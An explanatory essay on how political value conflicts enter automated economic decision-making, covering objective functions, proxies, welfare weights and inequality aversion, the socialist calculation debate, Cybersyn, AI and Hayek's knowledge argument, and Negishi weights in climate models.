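# Ethical risks of AI in global economic management: how political value conflicts enter automated economic decisions

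## How an economic goal becomes a machine's objective

Governments, central banks and international bodies manage economies by setting taxes, interest rates, carbon prices, public loans and aid payments. Some now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as forecasting inflation or ranking households that apply for aid. People disagree about what economic policy is for, who should gain from it, who should bear the cost, and how much people in other countries or later generations should count. Parliaments and elections exist partly to handle such conflicts. But a computer must be given a goal it can calculate, and any such goal favours some people over others. The ethical risk is that the choice of whom to favour is made inside a technical system, where few people see it and nobody has voted on it.

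An automated system's goal is called its objective function, which is the number that designers build the system to make as large or as small as possible. A delivery company can tell its software to minimise kilometres driven. In economic policy, the number has to stand for something like "a good outcome for the country", which nobody can measure directly in the way they can measure distance.

### From a loan scheme to a program

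In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a government lending money to businesses hit by the pandemic. The government must decide whether to lend to the firms with the most employees or the firms most likely to repay. Suppose it has enough money for only one of two applicants: a restaurant chain with 400 staff and heavy debts, and a software company with 12 staff and a full order book. A minister who worries about jobs and one who worries about public finances will rank them differently.

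Coyle argues that the two ministers can still run a loan scheme together if they agree on criteria, such as falling revenue and a maximum sum, without settling what the scheme is ultimately for. A simple program could apply those criteria as they stand, but for a program that learns or optimises, somebody would first have to tell it to save jobs, to maximise repayments, or to mix the two in some proportion. Weighting them equally would also be a choice about what the scheme is for.

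If they choose jobs, the program cannot observe "jobs saved" directly, so it uses a figure such as the number of people on the payroll in March. That figure is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want, as income does for well-being. Payroll counts leave out freelancers, and they treat a ten-hour contract like a forty-hour one unless someone decides otherwise, so the choice of proxy affects which firms get money. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, gives similar examples from city government. Officials who measure air quality must choose which particle sizes to record, how high to mount the sensors and whether to put them in parks, in streets or beside kindergartens. Police software that forecasts crime from the type and place of past offences will mark some districts as hot spots; if its designers add the money value of the damage,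 the main hot spots become the business and financial districts, though neither version contains a mistake. Prices are perhaps the most familiar proxy in economics, and Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI systems that optimise narrow market value can disregard wider ethical values and impose costs on the rest of society.

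Most systems also learn from records that someone has to choose. British officials made such a choice when the pandemic stopped school examinations. Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades. It gave most weight to each school's past results, so the best pupils at schools with poor results lost out. Officials exempted small classes because they had too few pupils for the method, which spared affluent private schools. The government abandoned the results after a few days of uproar. Its aim of preventing grade inflation was defensible, but the Brookings essay stresses that the government had not stated it publicly beforehand, when statisticians might have warned of the consequences. A loan program trained on past repayments would have a related problem, because firms that banks had always turned away would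 have no repayments to show.

Some systems learn by trial and error instead of from historical records. In this method, called reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a numerical reward, often inside a simulation. The developers make political judgements when they define the reward and decide how the simulated people behave.

The designers also decide which options the program may consider, such as lending a firm half of what it asked for, attaching a ban on dismissals, or proposing a grant instead of a loan. The program cannot choose an option they leave out, however good it would have been. *AI Narrative Breakdown* applies this to the hope that AI could end world hunger. Before any search for the best strategy, someone must decide whether the options include cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties or redistributing food for free, and who would pay. On this argument,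 the hope for an "apolitical" solution is circular, because the machine cannot start without the agreement that its promoters expect it to produce.

The designers must also decide whose gains and losses enter the calculation. For the loan scheme, the list should presumably include employees and taxpayers. It is less clear whether it should include competitors who lose customers to a subsidised firm, workers at a supplier's factory abroad, or the taxpayers who will service the debt in thirty years. Anyone left out has a weight of zero. In global matters, this choice can matter more than the rest of the design, because a carbon price or an interest rate in one large economy affects people outside it who have no vote there.

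### Three ways of adding people up

Once the list exists, another rule must combine everyone's situation into one number, so that a planner can rank policies. Economists call this rule a social welfare function. *Optimal Voting* (2026), a study of election rules, uses the same definition, with each voter's utility (how well off an outcome leaves that person) as the input and a single value as the output. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that the number represents the evaluation of a judge who looks at the distribution from outside. It does not measure a quantity called society's welfare, although the name may suggest that it does.

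Take two groups of equal size and three policies. The figures are average yearly incomes in thousands, and everyone accepts the forecasts behind them.

| Policy | Richer group | Poorer group | Sum | Product | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | **120** | 2,000 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 110 | **2,800** | 40 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 95 | 2,250 | **45** |

Policy A has the largest sum, so it ranks first under the utilitarian rule, which uses only the total. Policy B has the largest product, which economists call Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. Because the incomes are multiplied, a very low income for one group sharply lowers the product. Policy C leaves the worst-off group in the best position, which is the egalitarian or Rawlsian criterion, named after the philosopher John Rawls. Three people who agree on every consequence of every policy can therefore still choose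 different policies, because each applies a different criterion.

Each of these rules can give awkward results. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of how to distribute resources while protecting personal data, notes that under the sum, a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 is as good as one where everyone has 0.5. The product and the worst-off rule have the opposite problem, because one person with welfare 0 brings the score to 0 however well everyone else does. The worst-off rule would also rank policy C above one that gave the groups 1,000 and 44.

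A planner can express the same choices more directly through welfare weights, which set how much a gain to one person or group counts in the total compared with the same gain to another. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) defines social welfare as an average over the population in which each person's utility is multiplied by a weight the planner chooses. In the example, suppose an extra thousand for the richer group counts once and an extra thousand for the poorer group counts *w* times. Policy A ranks first if *w* is below 1.5, B if it is between 1.5 and 4, and C if it is above 4. A parliament could debate the value of *w* much more easily than a formula hidden in code.

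### One parameter for inequality aversion

The sum, the product and the worst-off rule look like separate doctrines, but they belong to one family. The British economist Tony Atkinson built his inequality measure on it in 1970. For *n* people with incomes *x₁* to *xₙ*, the formula is

W = (1/n) × [x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)] / (1−ε)

where ε (epsilon) stands for the judge's aversion to inequality. At ε = 0 the formula is the plain average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As ε rises, extra income for people who already have a lot adds less and less to the score. The formula breaks down at exactly ε = 1, where economists use the average of the logarithms of income instead, and this ranks policies as the product does. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

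Few people have an opinion about the right value of ε, so Atkinson proposed a thought experiment. He imagined carrying a dollar from one person to a poorer person in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Creedy calculates the answer for a donor with twice the recipient's income. Someone with ε = 1 would accept a loss of up to 50 cents, while someone with ε = 0.2 would accept only 13 cents.

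In the three-policy example, A ranks first when ε is below about 0.38, B when ε is between about 0.38 and 4.3, and C when it is higher. In terms of the same bucket, a judge who tolerates a leak of less than about 23 cents should choose A, and only a judge who tolerates more than about 95 cents should choose C. Policy B therefore suits a wide range of opinion, which a designer who tried only the sum and the worst-off rule would not discover.

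The inequality aversion parameter changes what a machine does as well as how a planner grades it. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) studied an AI assistant that can ask users about their tastes before it produces something for them. Answering takes effort, but without the questions the assistant makes guesses that suit the majority. They tested this on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. For the same people with the same tastes, the best number of questions was 4 when inequality aversion was set to zero and 9 when it was set to 5, while at 10 the assistant did best to ask about all ten kinds.

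### Weights that nobody chose

Designers who feel uneasy about welfare weights cannot avoid them by leaving them out, because an unweighted sum gives everyone a weight of one. If the sum is in money, a pound for a millionaire then counts as much as a pound for a pensioner. There are respectable arguments for equal weights, such as that the tax system should do the redistributing and other policies should maximise the total, but equal weighting is still a position. As Rosenfeld and Xu put it, even uniform weights make "a statement".

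They extend the argument to systems that seem to have no social goal. Developers usually train a predictive model to be right as often as possible. Mathematically, this is a social welfare function in which each person gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and everyone has equal weight. No model is right about everyone, so training determines who gets the correct predictions. Their example is a school with money to help some students pass a final exam. The school trains a model on earlier programmes to predict which students the help will work for, and admits students accordingly. This may maximise the number of passes, but it ignores which students receive the help and how much a pass would be worth to each.

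Defaults can also come from mathematical convenience. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* uses the sum, which is the utilitarian rule, partly because its privacy techniques handle sums well, while the product and the minimum react too strongly to a single person's data. The paper states this reason and leaves the other rules for later work. But an agency that adopted its method would also adopt the utilitarian rule, for a reason unrelated to justice.

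The same problem affects the most common measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, a statistician lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The coefficient is twice the area between that curve and the straight line of perfect equality. Creedy explains that this measure, which looks purely descriptive, corresponds to a welfare function with weights fixed by rank. The largest income gets a weight of 1, and the smallest gets a weight equal to the number of people. With two groups, the poorer group's income counts double, so policy B scores 150, and A and C tie at 140.

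That result holds only when the score also includes average income. A program that minimised the Gini coefficient alone would choose C, and it would rank all three policies below an economy in which both groups had an income of 10. Creedy, following Atkinson, holds that there is no "correct" way to measure inequality. An advantage of Atkinson's measure is that ε is visible, so people can object to it.

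### Facts, values and the meaning of "fair growth"

Ministers who disagree over policies A, B and C may disagree about the facts or about values. If policy A would give the poorer group 30 and not 20, for example, its product rises to 3,000 and a supporter of the product rule should switch from B to A. Better data can settle that kind of dispute, but not one about values, such as whether a gain to the poorer group should count twice as much as the same gain to the richer one.

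The ministers may also disagree about what their words mean. Suppose both have promised "fair growth", and the two groups have 50 and 18 today. If fair growth means that everyone gains something, A and B qualify but C does not, because it leaves the richer group where it was. If it means that the gap must not widen, B and C qualify but A does not. The ministers may not know that they disagree until someone shows them the three policies. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test to measure ambiguity in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask a varied panel whether a written policy permits or prohibits each of a list of concrete cases. A case scores 0 when the panel agrees and 1 when its verdicts split evenly, and the text's ambiguity is the average score across the cases.

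Politicians often have good reasons to leave such goals vague. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the results "incompletely theorized agreements". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who disagree deeply can still write a constitution together because they agree on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law". The promise of fair growth is an agreement of this kind. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how the parties to a legal dispute can accept a particular outcome without sharing a principle behind it, as in the loan scheme. Sunstein regards this second kind of agreement as a source of social stability and a way of showing mutual respect.

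To rank options A, B and C, an optimising program must give each a score, which requires a single definition of a goal such as "fair growth". A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words, can produce a plan from the instruction "promote fair growth", but it supplies the missing definition itself. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and others in which different executors of the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. The definition, which vague wording once left open to later negotiation, then depends on which model the ministry uses.

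Making a vague economic goal precise enough for a machine may lose less support than defenders of vagueness suppose. Dong and colleagues tested whether vague proposals attract wider support, using online consultations on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Voters in each consultation fell into two camps, and the researchers measured common ground by the lower of the two camps' approval rates. Vaguer statements did no better on this measure. In a British experiment where an AI system drafted compromise statements for small groups, vaguer drafts drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed.

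This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers used simulated raters to score ambiguity in these datasets, and in the one area where they compared such scores with human judgements, the correlation was moderate (0.48). They also accept that ambiguity may still help political elites strike bargains, the situation Coyle and Sunstein have in mind. Coyle accepts that more openness about objectives could eventually be healthy for democracies, though uncomfortable, but she doubts it would resolve conflicts where people distrust the institution running the system. Arrow's theorem complicates the obvious remedy, voting on the objective. The theorem is discussed with the redistribution rule trained to win votes, and the wider proposals for choosing an objective need separate discussion.

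### Forecasting, advising and deciding

How much this matters in practice depends on the job officials give the system. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the loan scheme, an AI system that forecasts each firm's chance of repaying leaves the jobs minister and the budget minister free to keep disagreeing, because both can use the figure. Values still affect the forecast, though less, through judgments such as whether it is worse to reject a sound firm or to fund a failing one. A system that recommends ranks the applicants, so it needs an objective, but an official can overrule it. When the system decides and pays out the money, its objective becomes the policy.

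The United Arab Emirates has chosen an advisory role for AI. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Cabinet has since launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" that analyses the programmes, policies and legislation it considers. Ministers still make the decisions, but an analysis that reports a bill's effect on total output and omits its effect on the poorest tenth of the population will steer their discussion.

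Albania has a chatbot with the title of minister, but it appears to have less authority than the title suggests. In September 2025 parliament approved a government that included the chatbot, Diella, and gave it a role in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A year later, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Diella's part in tenders was still unclear, the head of the procurement agency described the project as under development, and the government had never named a person with legal responsibility for Diella's decisions. The opposition has taken the question of legal responsibility to the Constitutional Court. Prime Minister Edi Rama has also announced a companion system, Gjoni, and Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports his promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by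 hand. The government's Media and Information Agency says in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology supports every step while humans make the decisions.

Official descriptions can also understate a program's role. If a loan officer has two hundred files to clear in a day and approves whichever ones the program ranks highest, the program is deciding, whatever its official role. Coyle and Weller, in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that some of the hardest problems with such systems concern the accountability of the organisations that use them, not the technology. A rejected restaurant owner may learn exactly how the program scored her application but find no one who will defend the decision to put repayments ahead of jobs.

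## Planning an economy by computer

Before electronic computers existed, economists were already arguing about whether a calculation could run an economy. The socialist calculation debate began around 1920, when revolutionary governments in central Europe were considering plans to replace markets with central planning. Early participants disagreed about whether planners could ever work out an efficient plan, which is the question people often remember. They also disagreed about whether a plan could have a single measure of success, which any program with an objective function needs.

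### Coal, labour and later generations

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath had studied war economies, in which governments planned quantities of food, fuel and ammunition directly. In March 1919 the revolutionary government of Bavaria made him president of its central planning office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he asked for the status of a non-political administrator because he regarded the work as technical. His own economic theory gives good reasons to doubt that the work was technical.

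In 1928 Neurath asked whether a country should protect its coal deposits or put more strain on its workers. He thought the answer depended partly on whether people expected engineers to develop water power or solar heat. If they do, they can burn coal freely and spare the workers, but if they fear that "thousands will freeze to death in the future", they may prefer to save coal and rely more on human labour. Engineers can estimate the tonnes of coal and the hours of work, but they can't calculate how much exhausting work today is justified to keep homes warm a century from now. Neurath concluded that nobody could choose between plans by giving each one a score and picking the highest.

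He rejected money and hours of labour as common units. He also rejected pleasure, because it has no agreed zero point or unit even for one person, let alone a whole population. His objection supports Creedy's point that a social welfare function expresses a judgement rather than measuring a quantity.

Neurath proposed "calculation in kind" instead. Statisticians would record living conditions such as food, housing, illness and hours of work, each in its own units. Experts would draft several plans, and the people's representatives would choose between them by an overall judgement. He compared this to a battleship captain weighing the range of his guns against his stores of food and ammunition without putting a price on a torpedo. The comparison has a weakness, because everyone on the ship is supposed to want to win the battle, while citizens disagree about what the economy is for.

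### What prices can and cannot compare

The economist Ludwig von Mises published a reply to Neurath in 1920. He was willing to assume that planners knew which consumer goods society needed, but argued that they could not work out the most economical way to produce them. A city can heat its homes with coal or with electricity from a dam, and both require steel, machines and labour that other industries could use. In a market, the price of steel reflects what those industries would pay for it, so an engineer can compare the cost of the two projects. If the state owns all the mines, mills and machines, nobody trades them, so the engineer has no market prices to use in the comparison.

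The philosopher John O'Neill takes Mises to mean that every rational choice requires a single unit of measurement. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, disagrees, citing Mises's example of a power station that would spoil a waterfall. If the station would earn 50 million more than it cost but drive away tourists who spend 20 million, keeping the waterfall costs 30 million. Mises wanted decision-makers to know that figure, but he held that they also had to consider the waterfall's beauty, which could not enter the calculation.

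Mises and Neurath therefore agreed that some values have no price. They disagreed about whether people could manage the rest of the economy without a common unit. Mises accepted that a socialist government could easily decide whether it wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but he did not think anyone could trace such a choice back through all the machines and materials involved. Greenwood finds Neurath's answer unsatisfactory because Neurath saw no need to look for non-market ways of making production costs at least partly comparable.

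Mises's argument is less convincing on the interests of later generations. He held that market prices arise from the valuations of everyone who takes part in exchange, but people not yet born can't take part. Owners who expect coal to become more expensive may hold some back, which gives future buyers a little influence, but only if those buyers will have money and the owners are willing to wait. Among people alive now, a rich household's wishes affect prices more than a poor household's. Market prices therefore contain welfare weights too, although nobody chose them.

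### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Friedrich Hayek, who developed Mises's case, moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" he argued that nobody has all the facts an economic plan would need. A shipper knows which vessels will sail half empty this week, and a trader notices that a product is cheaper in the next town. Such facts change quickly, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it into words. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek saw decentralisation as a necessity that follows from the nature of knowledge, rather than as one of several ways to organise an economy.

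Prices allow people to respond to facts they do not know. When the price of copper rises, a builder uses less of it without needing to know that a mine has flooded. Prices also lead people to make discoveries. A manufacturer may look for a substitute for copper only because the price has risen. A planner could not have learned of that substitute earlier through a better questionnaire, because nobody had found it yet.

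### Solving the equations

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. By 1967 he thought computers had made the task much easier. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* quotes his answer to Hayek: "So what's the trouble?" Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was a calculating device from before the electronic age. He added that as a market adjusts toward the right prices, the changes bring gains and losses to different groups.

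Lange accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and that consumer goods would still be sold through markets. For long-term development, he wanted planners to choose an objective function and let a computer find the best plan. His example was to maximize the increase in national income over a given period. National income is an unweighted sum of money, so a gain counts the same whichever province receives it.

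He had in mind linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had helped to create. The planner lists the possible activities, the inputs each requires, the available amount of each input, and the value of each output. The method then finds the combination of activities with the highest total value. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles what it uses and what it produces.

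Take a district with 1,200 tonnes of coal. Heating a home for the winter takes 3 tonnes, and making a tractor takes 6. If *H* is the number of homes and *T* the number of tractors, the district must satisfy

3H + 6T ≤ 1,200

and the program maximises H + wT, where *w* is the value of a tractor compared with a heated home.

| Value of a tractor (*w*) | Extra rule | Homes heated | Tractors | Score | Value of one more tonne of coal |
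|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0.33 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 200 | 600 | 0.50 |
| 3 | heat at least 250 homes | 250 | 75 | 475 | 0.50 |

The best plan switches completely when *w* passes 2, because a tractor uses twice as much coal as a home. All the coal goes to heating at 1.9 and to tractors at 2.1, although the amount of coal and the technology are the same. A planner who dislikes such extremes can add a rule, as in the last row, but the number 250 in that rule is another value judgement.

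The last column gives the shadow price of coal, which is how much the score would rise if the district had one more tonne. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) explain in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that shadow prices show what a planner gives up by using an input for one thing instead of another. They give a planned economy something similar to the prices that Mises thought it would lack. Kantorovich called them "objectively determined valuations", but they depend on the objective somebody has chosen. In the table, the shadow price of coal rises by half when the planner values tractors differently.

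### What a Soviet plan should maximise

Kantorovich began in the late 1930s with a problem from a plywood trust, which wanted as much output as possible from its machines, in the right proportions. The trust had already set the goal, so solving the problem required no judgement about what is good for society. When Soviet economists applied his mathematics to the whole country, they had to decide what the plan should maximise, and they disagreed about it.

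Kantorovich usually took the proportions of final goods as given and maximised the number of complete sets. Viktor Novozhilov, an economist in Leningrad, fixed the list of goods and minimised the labour needed to make them. In the 1960s, economists at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow wanted a broader criterion based on consumer welfare. Orthodox Marxists attacked this whole school because prices that reflected scarcity seemed to contradict the doctrine that labour is the source of value.

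These criteria would have distributed power differently. Planning for fixed proportions or a fixed list leaves the choice between tractors and heated homes to the political leadership, which has to state it openly in the plan. A welfare criterion puts the choice in a formula that economists write. The Soviet government never ran the whole economy on any of these criteria.

### What Cybersyn automated

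Chile tried a more modest use of computers. In 1971 the socialist government of Salvador Allende, which was nationalising much of Chilean industry, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a system for running the state's factories. Project Cybersyn connected factories to the capital, Santiago, by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output and absenteeism, and a program compared them with the expected range. If a figure looked abnormal, the program alerted the factory's managers, and the problem went to a higher level only if they failed to solve it in time.

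The Mises Wire article links Allende's Chile to Lange's prediction, but Cybersyn automated the detection of unusual figures and did not solve Lange's equations. People still chose which figures to collect, set production targets and prices, and decided how to respond to alerts. Designers prepared many of the screen displays in its futuristic operations room by hand, and the project remained a prototype. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to locate shortages and direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

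Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, considers Cybersyn important because it combined distributed reporting with human decisions, but does not regard it as proof that a computer could optimise a national economy. On values, Cybersyn was less ambitious than Lange's proposal. It had no objective function for the country, so ministers could still disagree about what the factories were for.

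### The modern case for planning

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since the early 1990s that computers can now plan an economy in detail. They start from the fact that industries use one another's products. Suppose mines burn a tenth of the coal they produce. To deliver 900 tonnes, they must produce 1,000. For a whole economy, planners write

x = Ax + d

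where *d* is the list of final goods that people want, *x* is the total production needed, and *A* is a table of how much of each product goes into making every other product. With millions of products, this becomes an enormous set of equations.

The time needed to compute a plan grows with the number of products, at a rate that depends on the method. Dapprich and Greenwood report that, with a standard method, the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of products, so twice as many products took about eight times as long. With Cockshott's method, doubling the products only a little more than doubles the time. He projected in 2019 that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, although by then researchers had calculated such plans only for test economies with few variables.

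Cockshott and Cottrell also explain where the list *d* would come from. Consumers would buy goods with tokens, and planners would raise the price of whatever ran short. They would then compare each price with the cost of production. If apples sold for more than they cost to produce, the next plan would include more apples. Cockshott and Cottrell measure cost in hours of labour. Jan Philipp Dapprich uses shadow prices instead, because labour time does not reflect the scarcity of natural resources such as coal.

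This mechanism values apples by what people buy, which depends on how many tokens they have. If people earn tokens by working, someone who cannot work has no influence on these values unless the state decides otherwise. The mechanism also assigns no value to flood defences or clean air, which nobody buys individually, or to the preferences of later generations, who have no tokens. Someone must therefore settle these matters politically before the computer calculates the plan.

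Economists who follow Mises and Hayek have objected mainly on other grounds. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that the planners' models assume someone already knows the efficient production methods, which markets exist to discover. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that the program can start with a large set of workable methods and find the economical ones itself. That answers part of the objection, but the program still cannot select a method nobody has listed. Dapprich and Greenwood concede that their approach so far plans for whole sectors, not individual firms. They also leave open what would motivate people in a planned economy to invent better methods.

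### Whether AI answers Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and because it allows the headquarters to process much more of that data.

They model an organisation such as a café chain. A branch manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only she can use that knowledge, she should own the café. If AI can transfer the knowledge to headquarters, central ownership may be better because headquarters can coordinate the branches. For *N* similar branches, of which headquarters can handle *K*, they show that central ownership produces more whenever

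λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could achieve alone. With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 branches, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some support in American retailing, where the four largest firms' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Much of this rise happened before modern AI, and they accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. They also expect local decisions to keep an advantage where cases are rare, tastes are unusual or a central decision would come too late, though they think these exceptions will shrink as AI improves.

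Their model is about firms, which have help that a national planner would lack. A supermarket chain can plan centrally because it buys its lorries and flour at market prices, and its customers can go elsewhere if it plans badly. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, doubts that even a very powerful language model could handle knowledge that, in Hayek's words, "cannot enter into statistics". He also points out that AI may undermine Hayek's case for markets, since a market in which a few companies control the leading models may not keep knowledge dispersed.

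Fernández Salguero tested planning against markets in a simulation with 150 industries and 140 firms. The score combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10, an ordinary market 0.31 and a market with better hedging 0.27. The planner also scored best under every set of weights tested. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner, so the results are a weaker answer to Hayek and Neurath than they appear. Only the planner could use the table of what each industry needs. In one typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so giving rights more weight could not count against planning.

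More computing power therefore answers Hayek only in part. It removes the objection that nobody could solve the equations in time, and AI may collect much of what the shipper and the trader know. But AI cannot collect discoveries that people have not made, and it does not give a factory manager a reason to be honest. If a low target makes his year easier, he will understate the factory's capacity to a computer just as he would to an official.

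### Whether more computing answers Neurath

None of this answers Neurath's objection. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the managers and the headquarters each pursue their own share of the proceeds, but the comparison between central and local ownership still depends on a single quantity, the total surplus that managers and headquarters produce together. Neurath doubted that such a quantity exists for a society.

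In the coal example, suppose a tractor is still worth 3, but the district may also leave coal in the ground for later generations. With no extra rule, the program turns all the coal into tractors if a saved tonne is worth less than 0.5, and saves all of it if a saved tonne is worth more. A faster computer would find this threshold sooner, but it would not find the value of a saved tonne, which depends on what people now alive think they owe to later generations.

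A critic of Neurath could defend a common unit on grounds of consistency. Suppose one ministry burns a tonne of coal to produce something worth 0.3, while another saves a tonne that would have produced something worth 0.8. If they swapped, the country would have the same amount of coal left and 0.5 more output. Using one value for saved coal in every ministry avoids this waste, which is a strong practical reason to agree on a number, though it does not settle what the number should be. The critic could also argue, less convincingly, that a common unit already exists, because a government that makes the tractors is acting as if a saved tonne were worth less than 0.5. But that figure comes from the decision, so it cannot also be the reason for it.

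Computers could also help with the method Neurath preferred. A planning office could calculate hundreds of plans, describe each in homes heated, tractors built and coal left in the ground, and let parliament choose without combining these into a single total. The office would still have considerable power over the result, because members of parliament can read only a few plans and cannot vote to save coal if none of those plans would save it.

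## Climate models that decide how much each region counts

Neurath doubted that coal saved for later generations could be given a value that planners could use in calculations. Climate economists now attempt something close to this for the whole world, several centuries ahead. They compare climate policies using integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. A typical result is a recommended carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. The price depends on estimates of the damage warming will do and on how much weight the modellers give each region and generation.

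### How the models add up welfare

The economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced one of the best-known regional models, RICE, in 1996. A later version divides the world into 12 regions. Production in each region causes emissions, the emissions raise temperatures and sea levels, and the warming reduces what the regions can produce later. A region can cut its emissions, which economists call abatement, but its people cannot also consume the money it spends on this. The program searches for the amount of abatement in each region and decade that gives the highest score. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, writes the score as

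W = Σₜ Σᵢ Lᵢₜ × αᵢₜ × u(xᵢₜ) / (1 + ρ)^t

The two sums run over years *t* and regions *i*. *L* is a region's population, α is its welfare weight, *x* is its consumption per head, and *u(x)* is the utility, or well-being, that the average person gets from that consumption. Dividing by (1 + ρ)^t makes later people's utility count for less simply because they live later.

The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, as ε does in Atkinson's formula. When η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and an extra dollar is worth 1/*x* to someone who consumes *x*. RICE uses an η of 1.5, so the value falls faster.

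The formula represents each region by one average inhabitant, so a loss to farm labourers in India counts no more than an equal loss to factory owners there. Lang acknowledges this limit, and some newer versions of RICE divide the population more finely.

### How Negishi weights freeze the distribution of income

Suppose two regions have equal populations, utility is logarithmic, and the average person consumes 50,000 dollars a year in the rich region and 2,500 in the poor one. An extra dollar then adds about 1/50,000 of a unit of utility in the rich region and 1/2,500 in the poor one, so it counts 20 times as much in the poor region.

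If both regions have a weight of one, the program can raise its score by moving money from the rich region to the poor one. Taking 1,000 dollars from each rich person lowers utility by 0.020, and giving it to each poor person raises utility by 0.336. The score keeps rising until everyone has 26,250 dollars. Modellers who wanted advice about carbon prices would therefore get a plan that includes some climate policy but consists mainly of the largest redistribution of income in history.

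Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. The modellers first run the program without weights, with each region on its own and no transfers between them. For each period, they calculate what an extra dollar is worth in each region and use the inverse as that region's weight. They then run the program again with these weights. Lang repeats the last steps until the weights stop changing.

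In the example, the inverse of 1/50,000 is 50,000 and the inverse of 1/2,500 is 2,500, so the weights are 20 to 1 in favour of the rich region. This cancels the 20 to 1 advantage of a dollar in the poor region. The transfer of 1,000 dollars now lowers the score, because the rich person's loss of 0.020 is multiplied by 20 to give 0.404, which is more than the poor person's gain of 0.336. A transfer in the other direction also lowers the score, so the existing distribution of income scores highest, whatever it is.

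The weights also change which climate policies look worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs each person in the rich region 10 dollars and spares each person in the poor region 1 dollar of damage. With equal weights, the program accepts it, as it would at any cost below about 20 dollars. With Negishi weights, the program rejects it because 10 is more than 1. These weights count small gains and losses within any one year at their dollar value, whichever region they fall in, as in the unweighted sum of incomes that Lange wanted to maximise.

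RICE's weights are more unequal than those in this example because the model uses the steeper utility curve. Lang finds that in 2025 the United States had a weight roughly 70 times that of Africa, the poorest region.

### Whether the weights are defensible

In 1960 Negishi proved that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, provided the weights fit what each person already owns. He designed the weights for this purpose, not to measure what is good for the world. Nordhaus defends their use on similar grounds, and he and Paul Sztorc wrote in 2013 that they did not see the solution as the work of a world central planner. On this view, RICE calculates what markets would do if emitters paid for the damage they caused, and a reader who finds the distribution of income unjust should not take the result as moral advice.

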